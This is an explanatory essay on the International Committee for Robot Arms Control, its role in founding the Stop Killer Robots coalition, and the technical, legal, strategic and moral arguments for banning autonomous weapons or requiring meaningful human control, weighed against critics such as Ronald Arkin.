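# The International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

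## How the committee and the campaign began

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a small association of researchers who want governments to agree a treaty against autonomous weapons. Four academics founded it in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. In 2012 it helped to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, and ICRAC members have spoken at the United Nations talks on such weapons since these began in 2014. Readers easily confuse ICRAC with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a separate body. The ICRC describes itself in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* as a neutral, impartial and independent humanitarian organisation, whereas ICRAC has been an advocacy group from the start.

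*Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), the founders' account of ICRAC's early years, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone such as the American Predator falls outside this definition. The Predator could navigate and search for targets, but an operator thousands of miles away in Nevada decided when to fire (Sharkey, 2009, *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*).

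Sharkey's example of a borderline weapon was the BLU-108, a small munition that parachutes towards the ground and releases four warheads, each with sensors that look for hot objects such as vehicles. The warheads pick their own targets and cannot tell an army lorry from a bus. Sharkey thought the weapon stayed within the law only because a person had judged where to drop it and it could reach no further than about 820 feet from that spot. The autonomous vehicles then being planned could travel as far as their fuel or batteries allowed.

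Two rules of the law of war recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at military targets. It also protects soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. Proportionality forbids attacks that can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. ICRAC's founders doubted that a machine could apply either rule.

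### Four researchers and a mission statement

All four founders had written about military robots before they met. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was known to the British public from BBC programmes about robots. In *Moral and Legal Aspects of Military Robots* (Sharkey 2010), an interview he evidently gave before ICRAC existed, he recalls that journalists began asking him about military uses, so he read every American military plan for robots he could find. Knowing the limits of the technology, he was shocked by the push towards machines that would use lethal force on their own. He acknowledged that he had no background in ethics, but he had access to the press. He told Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) that he sought press attention because unmanned vehicles were being used to kill and no longer just to watch.

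Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, had worked on disarmament for 25 years, partly on automatic sensors for checking that states keep their agreements. He worried mostly about relations between states. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* (Altmann, 2010), he expected an arms race once the United States lost its near-monopoly of armed drones, and he feared that the new uninhabited vehicles would weaken existing treaties. For instance, an armed ground robot might not fit any definition of a tank or armoured vehicle in the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. He also thought the number of civilians dying in remotely piloted attacks in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan was already alarming.

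Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology in the United States, came to the subject through a documentary film about emotional robots, which led to an invitation to write on robot ethics. He thought the field should work out "how to keep real robots from doing real harm to real people", and he saw the most obvious danger, and by far the most funding, in the military. In *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (Asaro, 2010), he objected to the drone strikes in Pakistan, with which the United States was not at war, because the technology had made possible a use of force that politics would otherwise have ruled out. He called for an international ban on autonomous lethal systems and for "significant human involvement" in every use of lethal force. He left the meaning of that phrase open for discussion, and diplomats are still arguing over its successor, "meaningful human control".

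Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne, had earlier asked in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) who should bear responsibility when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. Sparrow (2010) counted at least 23 distinct ethical issues with military robots.

Sparrow's *Predators or Plowshares* (2009), published a few months before ICRAC was founded, is the nearest thing to a blueprint for it. Sparrow granted that robotic weapons were militarily useful and might even make some fighting more ethical. He did not think that killing from a distance justified arms control by itself, since armed forces already shelled from ships and bombed from B-52s. He argued for arms control because robotic weapons could make war more likely. Governments might fight more readily if few of their own soldiers would die, and armed drones loitering for long periods just outside a rival's airspace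 would leave that rival little time to work out whether an attack had begun. He proposed limits on range and mission length and, "more controversially", some way of resisting the drive towards autonomous weapons. He complained that most critics of these weapons only called for more ethical debate, and he wanted to find out whether they were willing to act on their convictions.

Within months he had his answer from three of them. The four read each other's papers, found that they shared many concerns, and met in Sheffield, one of them by electronic link. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) they called on the international community to begin, urgently, a discussion about arms control for military robots. They wanted that discussion to consider five matters:

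- the potential of these systems to make armed conflict easier to start;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people";
- limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated systems, and on stationing them in ways that threaten other states;
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
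- a prohibition on robot weapons in space.

The founders asked only for talks, and only the second item is about autonomy as such. Sharkey gave the journalist Gibson (2010) a practical reason for treating remote-controlled and autonomous weapons together. He said outsiders would soon be unable to tell whether a vehicle had a remote pilot, a person operating only the weapons, or no human operator at all. He said the public already could not tell with the British Taranis aircraft and South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robots.

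The founding got more press than political attention. Popular Science's *No Nuke-Wielding Bots in Space, Pleads New Robot Arms Control Committee* (2009) mentioned *Battlestar Galactica* and *Terminator*, and a robotics blog whose criticism ICRAC later reposted called the committee "Well Intentioned But Kinda Ridiculous". Altmann admitted that few governments had responded and that most robotics researchers had not taken up the problem, although conference organisers, some of them military, kept inviting ICRAC's members to speak. A year later, The Register (2010) still wrote mockingly that "nobody serious" had paid Sharkey any attention, which was close to Altmann's own assessment of the response from governments.

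### The Berlin Statement

ICRAC held its first large meeting, a workshop on limiting armed remote-controlled and autonomous systems, in Berlin in September 2010. The German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust supported it. The founders invited lawyers, members of the military and arms control specialists because they wanted expertise they lacked. The New York Times, in a report that ICRAC reposted, also mentioned human rights advocates and government officials.

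The text that came out of the Berlin workshop, which ICRAC dates to October, went much further than the mission statement. Its supporters held that an arms control regime was urgently needed. The regime would prohibit any further development, acquisition, deployment or use of armed autonomous weapons. It would also prohibit robotic space weapons, and nuclear arms on new kinds of robotic system, including remotely operated ones. States could still keep fleets of ordinary armed drones, with limits on their range, payload and time on mission, and on how many of each class a state could field. The regime would also restrict armed vehicles below a minimum size.

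The ban on autonomy was based on the principle that machines must not control or decide on the use of force, and that at least one person must be personally and legally responsible for every such decision. The signatories applied this principle to killing, injuring or incapacitating someone, and to starting combat between military units or starting a war.

They then said that a treaty might exempt weapons and security systems in which automation "has long been customary", and cases where there was a compelling need for automation to protect human life from immediate threats. They named no systems, but the obvious candidates are defences that shoot down incoming missiles, such as Phalanx and Patriot, which Gibson, replying to readers of his article, called completely autonomous. The second exception could become very wide, since an army can describe almost any weapon as protecting lives. The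 signatories seem to have anticipated this, because they rejected the claim that military necessity would require robots to use force on their own initiative to defend themselves and prevail over opponents. They would welcome it if the principle made armed robots less effective in combat.

The Berlin Statement passed by majority vote, and twenty-one people signed it, including the four founders. ICRAC published it with a note that participants had disagreed about the wording and about the underlying ethics, policy and political strategy, and that some could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. ICRAC had chosen the guests and still did not persuade all of them, so the statement is good evidence of what ICRAC and its allies wanted in 2010 but much weaker evidence of what experts on military robots in general thought.

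Even people who signed disagreed about how to proceed. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two ethicists on the list, later wrote a paper for a journal issue that the founders edited. According to Altmann and colleagues' summary, they thought a blanket ban would face problems in defining autonomy and checking what a robot can do, and they preferred to start with an order from the US president limiting what American autonomous weapons may do. Sparrow, one of the founders, had already raised the problem of checking in 2009. He pointed out that two vehicles with the same engines, sensors and armament can differ only in their software, which engineers can develop in simulation, out of sight of any inspector.

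### From research group to coalition

The researchers could outline a treaty, but getting states to adopt one took different skills. People from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had those skills, and Richard Moyes was among the first of them to get in touch. He had worked for Landmine Action and co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition, and he later became managing partner of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation (NGO) concerned with the harm that weapons cause. Altmann and colleagues recall that after approaching them, he discussed the matter with other NGOs. Moyes and Sharkey had been in contact before ICRAC was founded, and Sharkey's article of early 2009 thanks Moyes for telling him about the BLU-108.

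Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012 to discuss how its concerns about autonomous weapons related to the law of war. Human Rights Watch was much larger and had led the efforts that produced the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons and the 1997 landmine treaty. The laser ban was the more useful precedent because states had agreed to it pre-emptively.

The idea of a ban also came from outside ICRAC. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, called for a ban on fully autonomous "attack and kill" weapons in April 2011, and the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and robots in warfare the following month. Article 36 called for a ban in March 2012. On 19 October 2012, representatives of several NGOs, including ICRAC, met in New York and decided to form a coalition to campaign for a treaty. Campaign to Stop Killer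 Robots (2013), the press release for the public launch, gives the number of founding organisations as seven, but ICRAC's founders name six.

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report on how fully autonomous weapons could violate the laws of war. Three days later, by the ICRAC founders' account, the US Department of Defense released a directive on such weapons. The directive came too soon to have been prompted by the report, but journalists and diplomats now had both a detailed case against the weapons and an official American policy on them to discuss. Altmann and colleagues date the start of serious discussion among governments to that month.

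The campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013, a day after 60 people from 33 NGOs had met there to plan. It called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and national laws. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was the first coordinator. Nine NGOs sat on the steering committee, including ICRAC, which supplied much of the technical knowledge. Sharkey, then ICRAC's chair, was a principal spokesperson, and Altmann and Asaro were listed as technical experts. The campaign quoted Sharkey as saying at the launch that killer robots were "computer-directed weapons systems" and nothing like self-willed Terminators.

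The coalition's demand left out much of ICRAC's original programme, including the limits on remotely piloted drones and the separate items on space and nuclear weapons. A ban on one kind of weapon that states had not yet adopted was probably easier to explain, and easier for dozens of organisations to agree on, than limits on the range and number of drones that several air forces were already flying. The narrower demand also achieved the founders' first aim. When 87 countries met in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the first part of the mission statement had been fulfilled.

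### ICRAC today

ICRAC remains small. Its membership page lists 38 people, eight of them in leadership roles. Most hold university posts, and all but about six work in Europe, the United States or Canada. Asaro is the chair and Sharkey the emeritus chair. The vice-chairs are Altmann, Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, and Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who signed the Berlin Statement. Sparrow is still a member. Moyes and staff of two other NGOs are also members, so the researchers and the campaigners are not fully separate groups.

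ICRAC says its members work in robotics, artificial intelligence, robot ethics, international relations and security, arms control, humanitarian and human rights law, and public campaigning. That description doesn't include a budget or a list of funders. The founders have acknowledged the two foundations that supported the Berlin workshop, but those grants were for a single event in 2010 and are little evidence of how ICRAC is funded now.

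Stop Killer Robots has grown to more than 270 NGOs working across 70 countries, according to its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*. It now asks for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, whereas in 2013 it asked for a comprehensive ban. ICRAC is one of its members. Three of ICRAC's leaders serve as liaisons to the coalition, but ICRAC leaves most of the mass campaigning to others and acts more like an in-house panel of experts. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on military AI in 2025, ICRAC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) endorsed everything the coalition had sent in and added two pages on one technical subject, the use of AI to choose targets.

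## The case for a ban and for human control

ICRAC's case has technical, strategic, legal and moral premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Asaro presented most of them to diplomats on 13 May 2025, in two short statements at an informal meeting of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The founders' papers and ICRAC's working papers explain them in more detail. Because AI has improved so much since 2009, it matters which premises depend on the limitations of machines and which would hold even if machines became very good.

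### Telling civilians from fighters

In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, Sharkey and Suchman (2013) saw two obstacles to robots distinguishing civilians from combatants. Cameras, lasers and heat sensors can show that something is a human being but little else about it. Programmers also lack a definition of a civilian that they can turn into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. Sharkey and Suchman thought robots might manage limited visual discrimination in narrow settings within 50 years.

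Campaigners for a ban were too pessimistic about machines' ability to recognise targets. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested general-purpose models from 2024 on recognising targets, without training them for the task. On one set of images, the best model scored about 65%, while the older baseline model scored at most 11%. No army should trust a weapon that is right 65% of the time, but newer models have since replaced those tested, and a purpose-built system would be a fairer test. Sparrow had already conceded in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2016) that arguments from distinction were "likely to falter" in some kinds of combat. A machine might well tell a military submarine from a civilian one, or sort radar signals in a fast air battle better than a person could.

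Better perception helps less with the missing definition. ICRAC (2025) focused on this problem in its April submission on AI-enabled targeting, in which software proposes targets to people. Developers train this software on records of people, buildings and "patterns of life" that someone has already sorted into vague classes such as "operatives" or "affiliates" of an armed group. A more capable model would reproduce those labels more faithfully, including the wrong ones. ICRAC also objected that armies were moving from targeting people whose visible conduct is a threat to targeting people suspected on statistical grounds.

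An American strike in Syria in 2019 may be an example of accurate detection followed by a wrongful attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses images with AI, detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected this. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but nobody established who was in it.

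### Testing, and the record so far

Asaro argued in ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) that tools for verifying and validating AI systems do not yet exist, "if they are possible at all". He said that data from past conflicts may not fit a new one, that current data are hard to collect in a war zone, and that every substantial update can break something that earlier tests had covered.

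Asaro's claim goes too far. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a hypothetical American programme for a targeting AI and finds that Defense Department guidance explicitly covers its testing. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), established methods such as defining failures in advance and monitoring systems in the field still give engineers a usable foundation, but engineers urgently need new measures. Neither paper shows that any particular weapon would pass such tests. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that average accuracy on a benchmark is poor evidence of how a weapon will behave in a new war, especially when an enemy is trying to create the situations that testers left out.

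Asaro also suspected that AI in current wars was increasing civilian harm, despite its reputation for precision. Airwars, which monitors such harm, documented 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before the US military introduced Maven's image analysis there in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. These figures come from a summary of Shabibi's article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. President Trump had also just designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the conditions for attacking, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures don't support the claim that AI made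 the strikes more careful, but they aren't enough to conclude that it made them worse.

Critics of military AI now most often cite the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the US military was using the Maven Smart System in that campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to Just Security, American intelligence still labelled the building as part of a military base, although a fence had separated the two for at least about ten years, and officers reportedly did not check the label against current images.

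Accounts of AI's part in the Minab school strike differ. In March, sources told Semafor that humans were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators blamed a combination of old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October. The facts known so far support ICRAC's warnings about stale data and speed much more than they support doubts about machine perception. Software that compared old and new satellite pictures might have caught the error. US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

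People appear to have approved the strikes in all these cases, so the cases are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. They are also awkward for ICRAC, because a human decision is the safeguard it asks for.

### Escalation

The strategic premise concerns how opposing armed systems react to each other. Asaro warned that a false sign of attack, or a simple sensor or computer error, could turn a crisis into a war too quickly for people to control. Leaders who did not understand their own systems might also become overconfident and strike first.

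Better AI would do little to remove this danger. Two systems that are reliable separately could cause a disaster when they interact. An army can test its weapons thoroughly and still not know how they will behave against a rival's secret software, a problem that Sharkey was raising by 2014.

The evidence is thin, however. Asaro cited no incident in which autonomous weapons had escalated a conflict. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) places leading language models in simulated nuclear crises, but it tests decisions that political leaders make, so it has little bearing on weapons that react to each other within seconds. States might also reduce the risk without a general ban, for example by keeping autonomous weapons away from tense borders.

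### Who answers for a killing

ICRAC's fullest statement of the legal premise is in a working paper by two of its members, an international lawyer and a philosopher. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) considers an attack by a machine that would be a war crime if a soldier had ordered it. Conviction under international criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The commander can say the machine's behaviour was unpredictable, and the programmers and manufacturers can say they each had only a small part in it, so a court might convict nobody. Civil claims could fail too, since American defence contractors generally have immunity for the design of weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* points out.

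Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two opponents of a ban, replied that trials after the event are only one of many ways to enforce the law of war. Sharkey and Suchman thought this dismissed the problem too quickly, but the reply weakens the argument for prohibition. Improved AI might make unlawful killings rarer without making it clearer whom to charge. Legislators could close part of the gap in accountability by making states pay compensation whether or not anyone was at fault. Removing the requirement of fault for war crimes would be harder, because convicting a commander who neither intended nor foresaw a killing would be unjust.

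### Judgements about value

Sharkey and Suchman divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition and aim that will do the least damage around a given target, and they accepted that a computer might help. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given how many civilians may die and what the attack would achieve.

In ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), Asaro described proportionality as a judgement about values: the value of a target to a military objective, of a power station to a community, and of a life. He argued that none of these is naturally a number, so any number a programmer assigns is arbitrary. Training a model to learn the values from data is worse in his view, because then no person has taken responsibility for them. He held that only a moral agent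 who understands these values may decide to end a life, and that machines are not moral agents "however sophisticated they may appear".

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in simulated wars, reflects the difference between the two legal rules. It counts how often the models choose purely civilian targets and treats any such choice as an apparent breach of distinction. It also counts attacks on sites with both civilian and military uses, but does not treat a high count as illegal, since each attack would need its own assessment of proportionality.

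Greater accuracy would not overturn Asaro's premise. Someone could still reject it by arguing that a future AI might understand values and count as a moral agent, or that the decider's understanding doesn't matter if fewer people die. Sparrow's version avoids the first objection because he asks what a combatant owes an enemy. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argued that sending a machine to choose whom to kill fails to respect the enemy's humanity. He admitted that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the weapon is just a commander's tool, what counts as disrespect depends largely on conventions, which can change.

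### Arkin's objection

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has been ICRAC's most persistent opponent on these questions. He judges autonomous weapons against how soldiers actually behave. Soldiers have always committed atrocities out of fear, revenge or frustration, and modern war puts them under pressures that nobody can reliably bear.

A robot feels no fear or anger. It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target, even if it might be destroyed. It may have better sensors than a person and combine information from many sources faster. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which may be why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin thought a machine could avoid this bias. A robot working beside soldiers could also record their violations and so discourage them.

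Arkin's design for such a machine included an "ethical governor", a program that would check each attack against the rules of engagement (Dabringer, *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, 2010). In 2009 he and Sharkey agreed that the technology was not ready, according to Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). Arkin expected the first successes in narrow situations and supported a moratorium until the machines met international standards. But he argued that if they could one day follow the law better than soldiers, a permanent ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and armies might have a duty to use them.

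In a reply written with Suchman, Sharkey objected partly to Arkin's language. Arkin had proposed a "guilt" function, a single number that goes up whenever a person reports an ethical violation. Once the number passes a set limit, the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey and Suchman compared this to a thermostat and suggested that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. They warned that words like guilt and compassion could persuade politicians that engineers had solved a problem when they had only labelled it. They also denied that soldiers' failings were a reason to automate, and preferred to spend the money on better training and closer monitoring.

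Asaro has added an answer that seems better. If a machine could distinguish civilians more accurately, an army could have it advise a soldier, who would still make the decision. Remote control already removes the operator's fear of dying. So Arkin needs to show that a machine acting alone would harm fewer civilians than a person advised by the same machine, when both attack similar targets under the same rules. The Somali figures cannot settle this, because they compare two periods with different rules and include no case of a machine acting alone.

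Arkin's argument is strongest where an adviser is no use, such as under the sea or when an enemy jams communications. If machines did better in a fair comparison in those settings, Sharkey's technical objection would fail there, but Sparrow would still object. He told Ethics & International Affairs that we should refuse to firebomb an enemy's kindergarten even if bombing it would shorten a war and save lives overall, and he thinks some weapons are wrong in the same way.

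### From prohibition to human control

In 2009 and 2010 the founders and their allies wanted to prohibit armed autonomous systems, with some exceptions for customary defences. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* describes "machines shall not decide to kill" as the possible core of a convention, because almost everyone found the idea of such machines abhorrent. But a ban on autonomy needs a definition of autonomy, and states could argue about that indefinitely.

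At the first UN meeting on the subject, in May 2014, Sharkey proposed asking how much control people have over a weapon instead of how autonomous the weapon is. Article 36 had been promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini say the phrase succeeded with diplomats because of its simplicity and "constructive ambiguity". Others saw the ambiguity as a defect. According to *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, nobody knows what the concept means in practice. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explained in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that it had deliberately chosen to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions".

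Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, drew on psychology to try to specify what human control should mean. People think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Automatic thinking jumps to conclusions and ignores missing evidence. Someone who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter when he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Automatic thinking also makes people accept what a computer suggests, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. Sharkey also cited the Patriot batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. The batteries' operators had very little time to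 intervene.

He therefore required that a commander know the situation at the target when starting an attack, notice changes, take an active part, have time to deliberate and be able to call the attack off quickly. ICRAC's working paper of the following year used nearly the same five levels of control but was more permissive:

| Level of control | Sharkey, 2018 | Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
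| 1. A person deliberates about the target before any attack | Ideal | Normal rule |
| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable with time to deliberate | Normal rule |
| 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets that people identified beforehand, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| 4. A program attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for defending sites or vehicles with people in them |
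| 5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

In 2014, Sharkey had thought that level 3 might be acceptable if the person had enough time. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow exceptions only by international agreement, partly because diplomats objected to rules that would cover defences such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. The Minab strike fits Sharkey's stricter view that a person who approves a target without time or reason to question the data adds little protection.

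Calling for human control instead of a ban changed the wording of the demand more than its aim. ICRAC (2018) told the Geneva talks that nobody could have meaningful human control of an autonomous weapon, because a weapon under such control would no longer be autonomous. Requiring human control of every weapon would therefore ban autonomous weapons without anyone having to define them.

By May 2025 the position had softened. Asaro followed the Red Cross's two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. He accepted that regulated weapons could "target autonomously" when the target was a military object by nature, such as a military vehicle or installation, if people could safely supervise the weapons. He would not allow automated attacks on people, or on civilian objects that an enemy was using for military purposes, even where the law permits attacking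 those objects. Sharkey's 2018 guidelines would have ruled out autonomous targeting in all three cases.

### A weapon that hunts radars

The Israeli Harpy is close to being a weapon limited to attacking radar installations. It circles over an area, picks up a radar signal, checks it against a database and attacks if the signal is not friendly. Such weapons are not new, as *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out, and a treaty that banned them would lose the support of states that already own them.

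Asaro would regulate this weapon because a military radar is a military object by nature. Whoever launches the weapon can decide beforehand that radars of this type, in this area, are worth destroying. Sensible rules might limit its range and flight time and require that someone can recall it.

Now the army gives the same weapon a profile of an enemy soldier, perhaps a human figure carrying a rifle. Asaro would prohibit this version. He granted that the law might treat infantry as military objects by nature, like tanks, but he saw a moral difference between attacking a tank with people inside and attacking the people. In war, killing is only a means of removing a threat, whereas killing people would be this machine's purpose. Its users would have authorised the deaths in advance without judging any of them. The difference is also practical, because a soldier, unlike a radar, can fall unconscious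 or clearly surrender at any moment and is then no longer a lawful target, as *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) explains.

A critic could start with Sharkey and Suchman's example of a targeted radar on the roof of a school or hospital. Destroying it requires a judgement about the people below, which Asaro holds no machine can make. He could answer that a person must first check the whole area, but that check becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies.

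The comparison with the tank is also open to objection. The tank's crew die just as the infantry do, and nobody has considered them individually either. Aiming directly at a human being can't be what makes the machine wrong, because a soldier with a rifle does the same and Asaro does not condemn it. If the lack of human judgement makes the machine wrong, the tank crew are killed without that judgement too. The practical argument about surrender is stronger, but it depends on what machines can recognise, so better AI could weaken it.

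Finally, the strategic premise does not support the line Asaro draws. An automatic attack on a nuclear-armed rival's early-warning radar could be mistaken for the start of a much larger war, and ICRAC would have more reason to fear that than a machine firing on a few soldiers.

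## Why researchers are asked to act themselves

Only states can make a treaty, so ICRAC has put its case for a ban to governments. It has also asked the people who build and study robots to press governments for one. The founders never set out their reasons for asking researchers in one place, but three can be pieced together from their interviews and articles. Researchers know what the machines cannot do, their work makes the weapons possible, and governments were not discussing the matter when ICRAC began.

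The claim about researchers' knowledge came first. In 2009 Sharkey complained to Times Higher Education that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction", and his paper *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* treated such misunderstandings as a major obstacle to preventing the weapons. He later gave a British parliamentary committee the example of REDOWL, a sniper detector that located a shot by sound and could turn and fire back at once. It would also fire at a ricochet, and possibly at a friendly soldier who had shot at the sniper. An engineer would foresee that problem sooner than a minister would. But Sharkey added that the ricochet problem had kept REDOWL out of service, so the people responsible for a weapon can sometimes find its faults without a campaign.

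Researchers may also contribute to these weapons without meaning to. Sparrow was writing about robot pets when he noticed how much robotics research the military paid for, and this was partly why he wrote *Killer Robots*.

Governments were slow. Sharkey called for international legislation in a Guardian article in August 2007, excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007). According to Just Security's *Scientists from 37 Countries Call for Ban on Autonomous Lethal Targeting*, states barely responded when an independent UN expert raised the subject in 2010. This part of the argument has been out of date since the UN talks began in 2014. ICRAC can still complain that the talks have not produced a treaty, but researchers are no better placed than other citizens to make that complaint.

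The other two premises support different duties. A researcher who knows that a machine will fail has a reason to say so, and one whose work may end up in a weapon has a reason to ask what the work is for, and perhaps to stop. Neither has to campaign for a treaty unless a treaty is also the right remedy, which depends on the case for a ban.

### What the founders say about duty

Sharkey is the only founder who explicitly states a duty for researchers, and it is a modest one. He told Times Higher Education that academics are responsible for warning people about the ethical problems their research raises. In his 2010 interview, he limited this to senior academics, because speaking out "is not a well rewarded career move". He held a research council fellowship for engaging the public, which he took to include taking people's concerns to policymakers. He thought his role had been to check claims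 about the technology, keep the issue in the media, argue with the military, lobby for international discussion and follow new developments.

Asaro wrote more about his fellow philosophers. He was disappointed that they had organised so little in response to military robots, and thought they could contribute if they engaged with the subject's real-world complexity. He also warned them to consider whether their own work might help to justify "some terrible new weapon". He wanted people to make sure that autonomous weapons did not enter service "without protest", but he did not say that researchers in particular had to protest.

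In *Say no to killer robots*, published in the magazine The Engineer in March 2013, Sharkey implied that engineers have a duty to act but did not say so outright. He called on them to "stand up and demand the prohibition" of autonomous lethal targeting, and gave his reason: "you are the ones who know just how limited machines can be". He ended by asking them to sign ICRAC's call for a ban, but did not ask anyone to leave a job. In *A call for engineers to stop autonomous killing machines now*, an ICRAC post about the article, he explained that many engineers cared about the killing of civilians but might not realise that their own work could be used in autonomous weapons.

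*Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2015 Scientific American essay written from inside the campaign, uses the strongest language. It compares an open letter by AI researchers that year with the 1955 letter in which Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others warned about nuclear weapons, and argues that in both cases the people who knew most were speaking up. It then asks whether "we" have a moral obligation to work towards a world without autonomous weapons. But "we" seems to mean everyone, and the essay goes on to urge campaigners to keep pressing states.

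In practice, ICRAC and its allies have asked researchers for three things: to testify, to sign petitions and to refuse work.

### Giving evidence

Sharkey's appearance before the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 is a fair example of testimony. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he is most useful on how machine learning fails. Developers test a trained system on examples it has not seen, but these come from the same domain as the training data. For example, they test a chess program on new games. Situations outside that domain keep arising in war. He described US marines in Afghanistan who were about to shoot a group of insurgents, saw that they were carrying a coffin, and let them pass. A developer could train a weapon to spare people carrying coffins, but every insurgent would then carry one to avoid being shot.

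He had less evidence about actual weapons, many of which are secret. He said the Turkish Kargu-2 was "apparently fully autonomous" but that he had not tested it himself. He believed it had been tested in Syria and Turkey, but had "no real evidence" yet. When a peer asked about landmines, he passed the question to Richard Moyes, who had worked on clearing them.

Testimony is the easiest of the three requests to defend, because the peers had invited him, could question him, and could ignore his advice.

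### The Scientists' Call

ICRAC's first large petition was open to computer scientists, engineers, AI experts, roboticists and "professionals from related disciplines". ICRAC had probably been collecting names since at least March 2013, when Sharkey appealed to engineers to sign. In October, ICRAC announced 272 signatures in *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013).

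ICRAC's *The Scientists' Call* (2012) states that there is no "clear scientific evidence" that robot weapons can identify targets or judge proportionality, or are likely to in the foreseeable future. It does not claim that machines never could, but it questions whether the weapons could meet the law's requirements, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy them. Its signatories also worry that autonomous weapons would obscure who is accountable, and that opposing systems would interact unpredictably. The last sentence says that decisions about violent force "must not be delegated to machines". This is a moral claim that does not depend on the technical evidence, and engineers who agreed only with the technical argument had to endorse it too if they signed.

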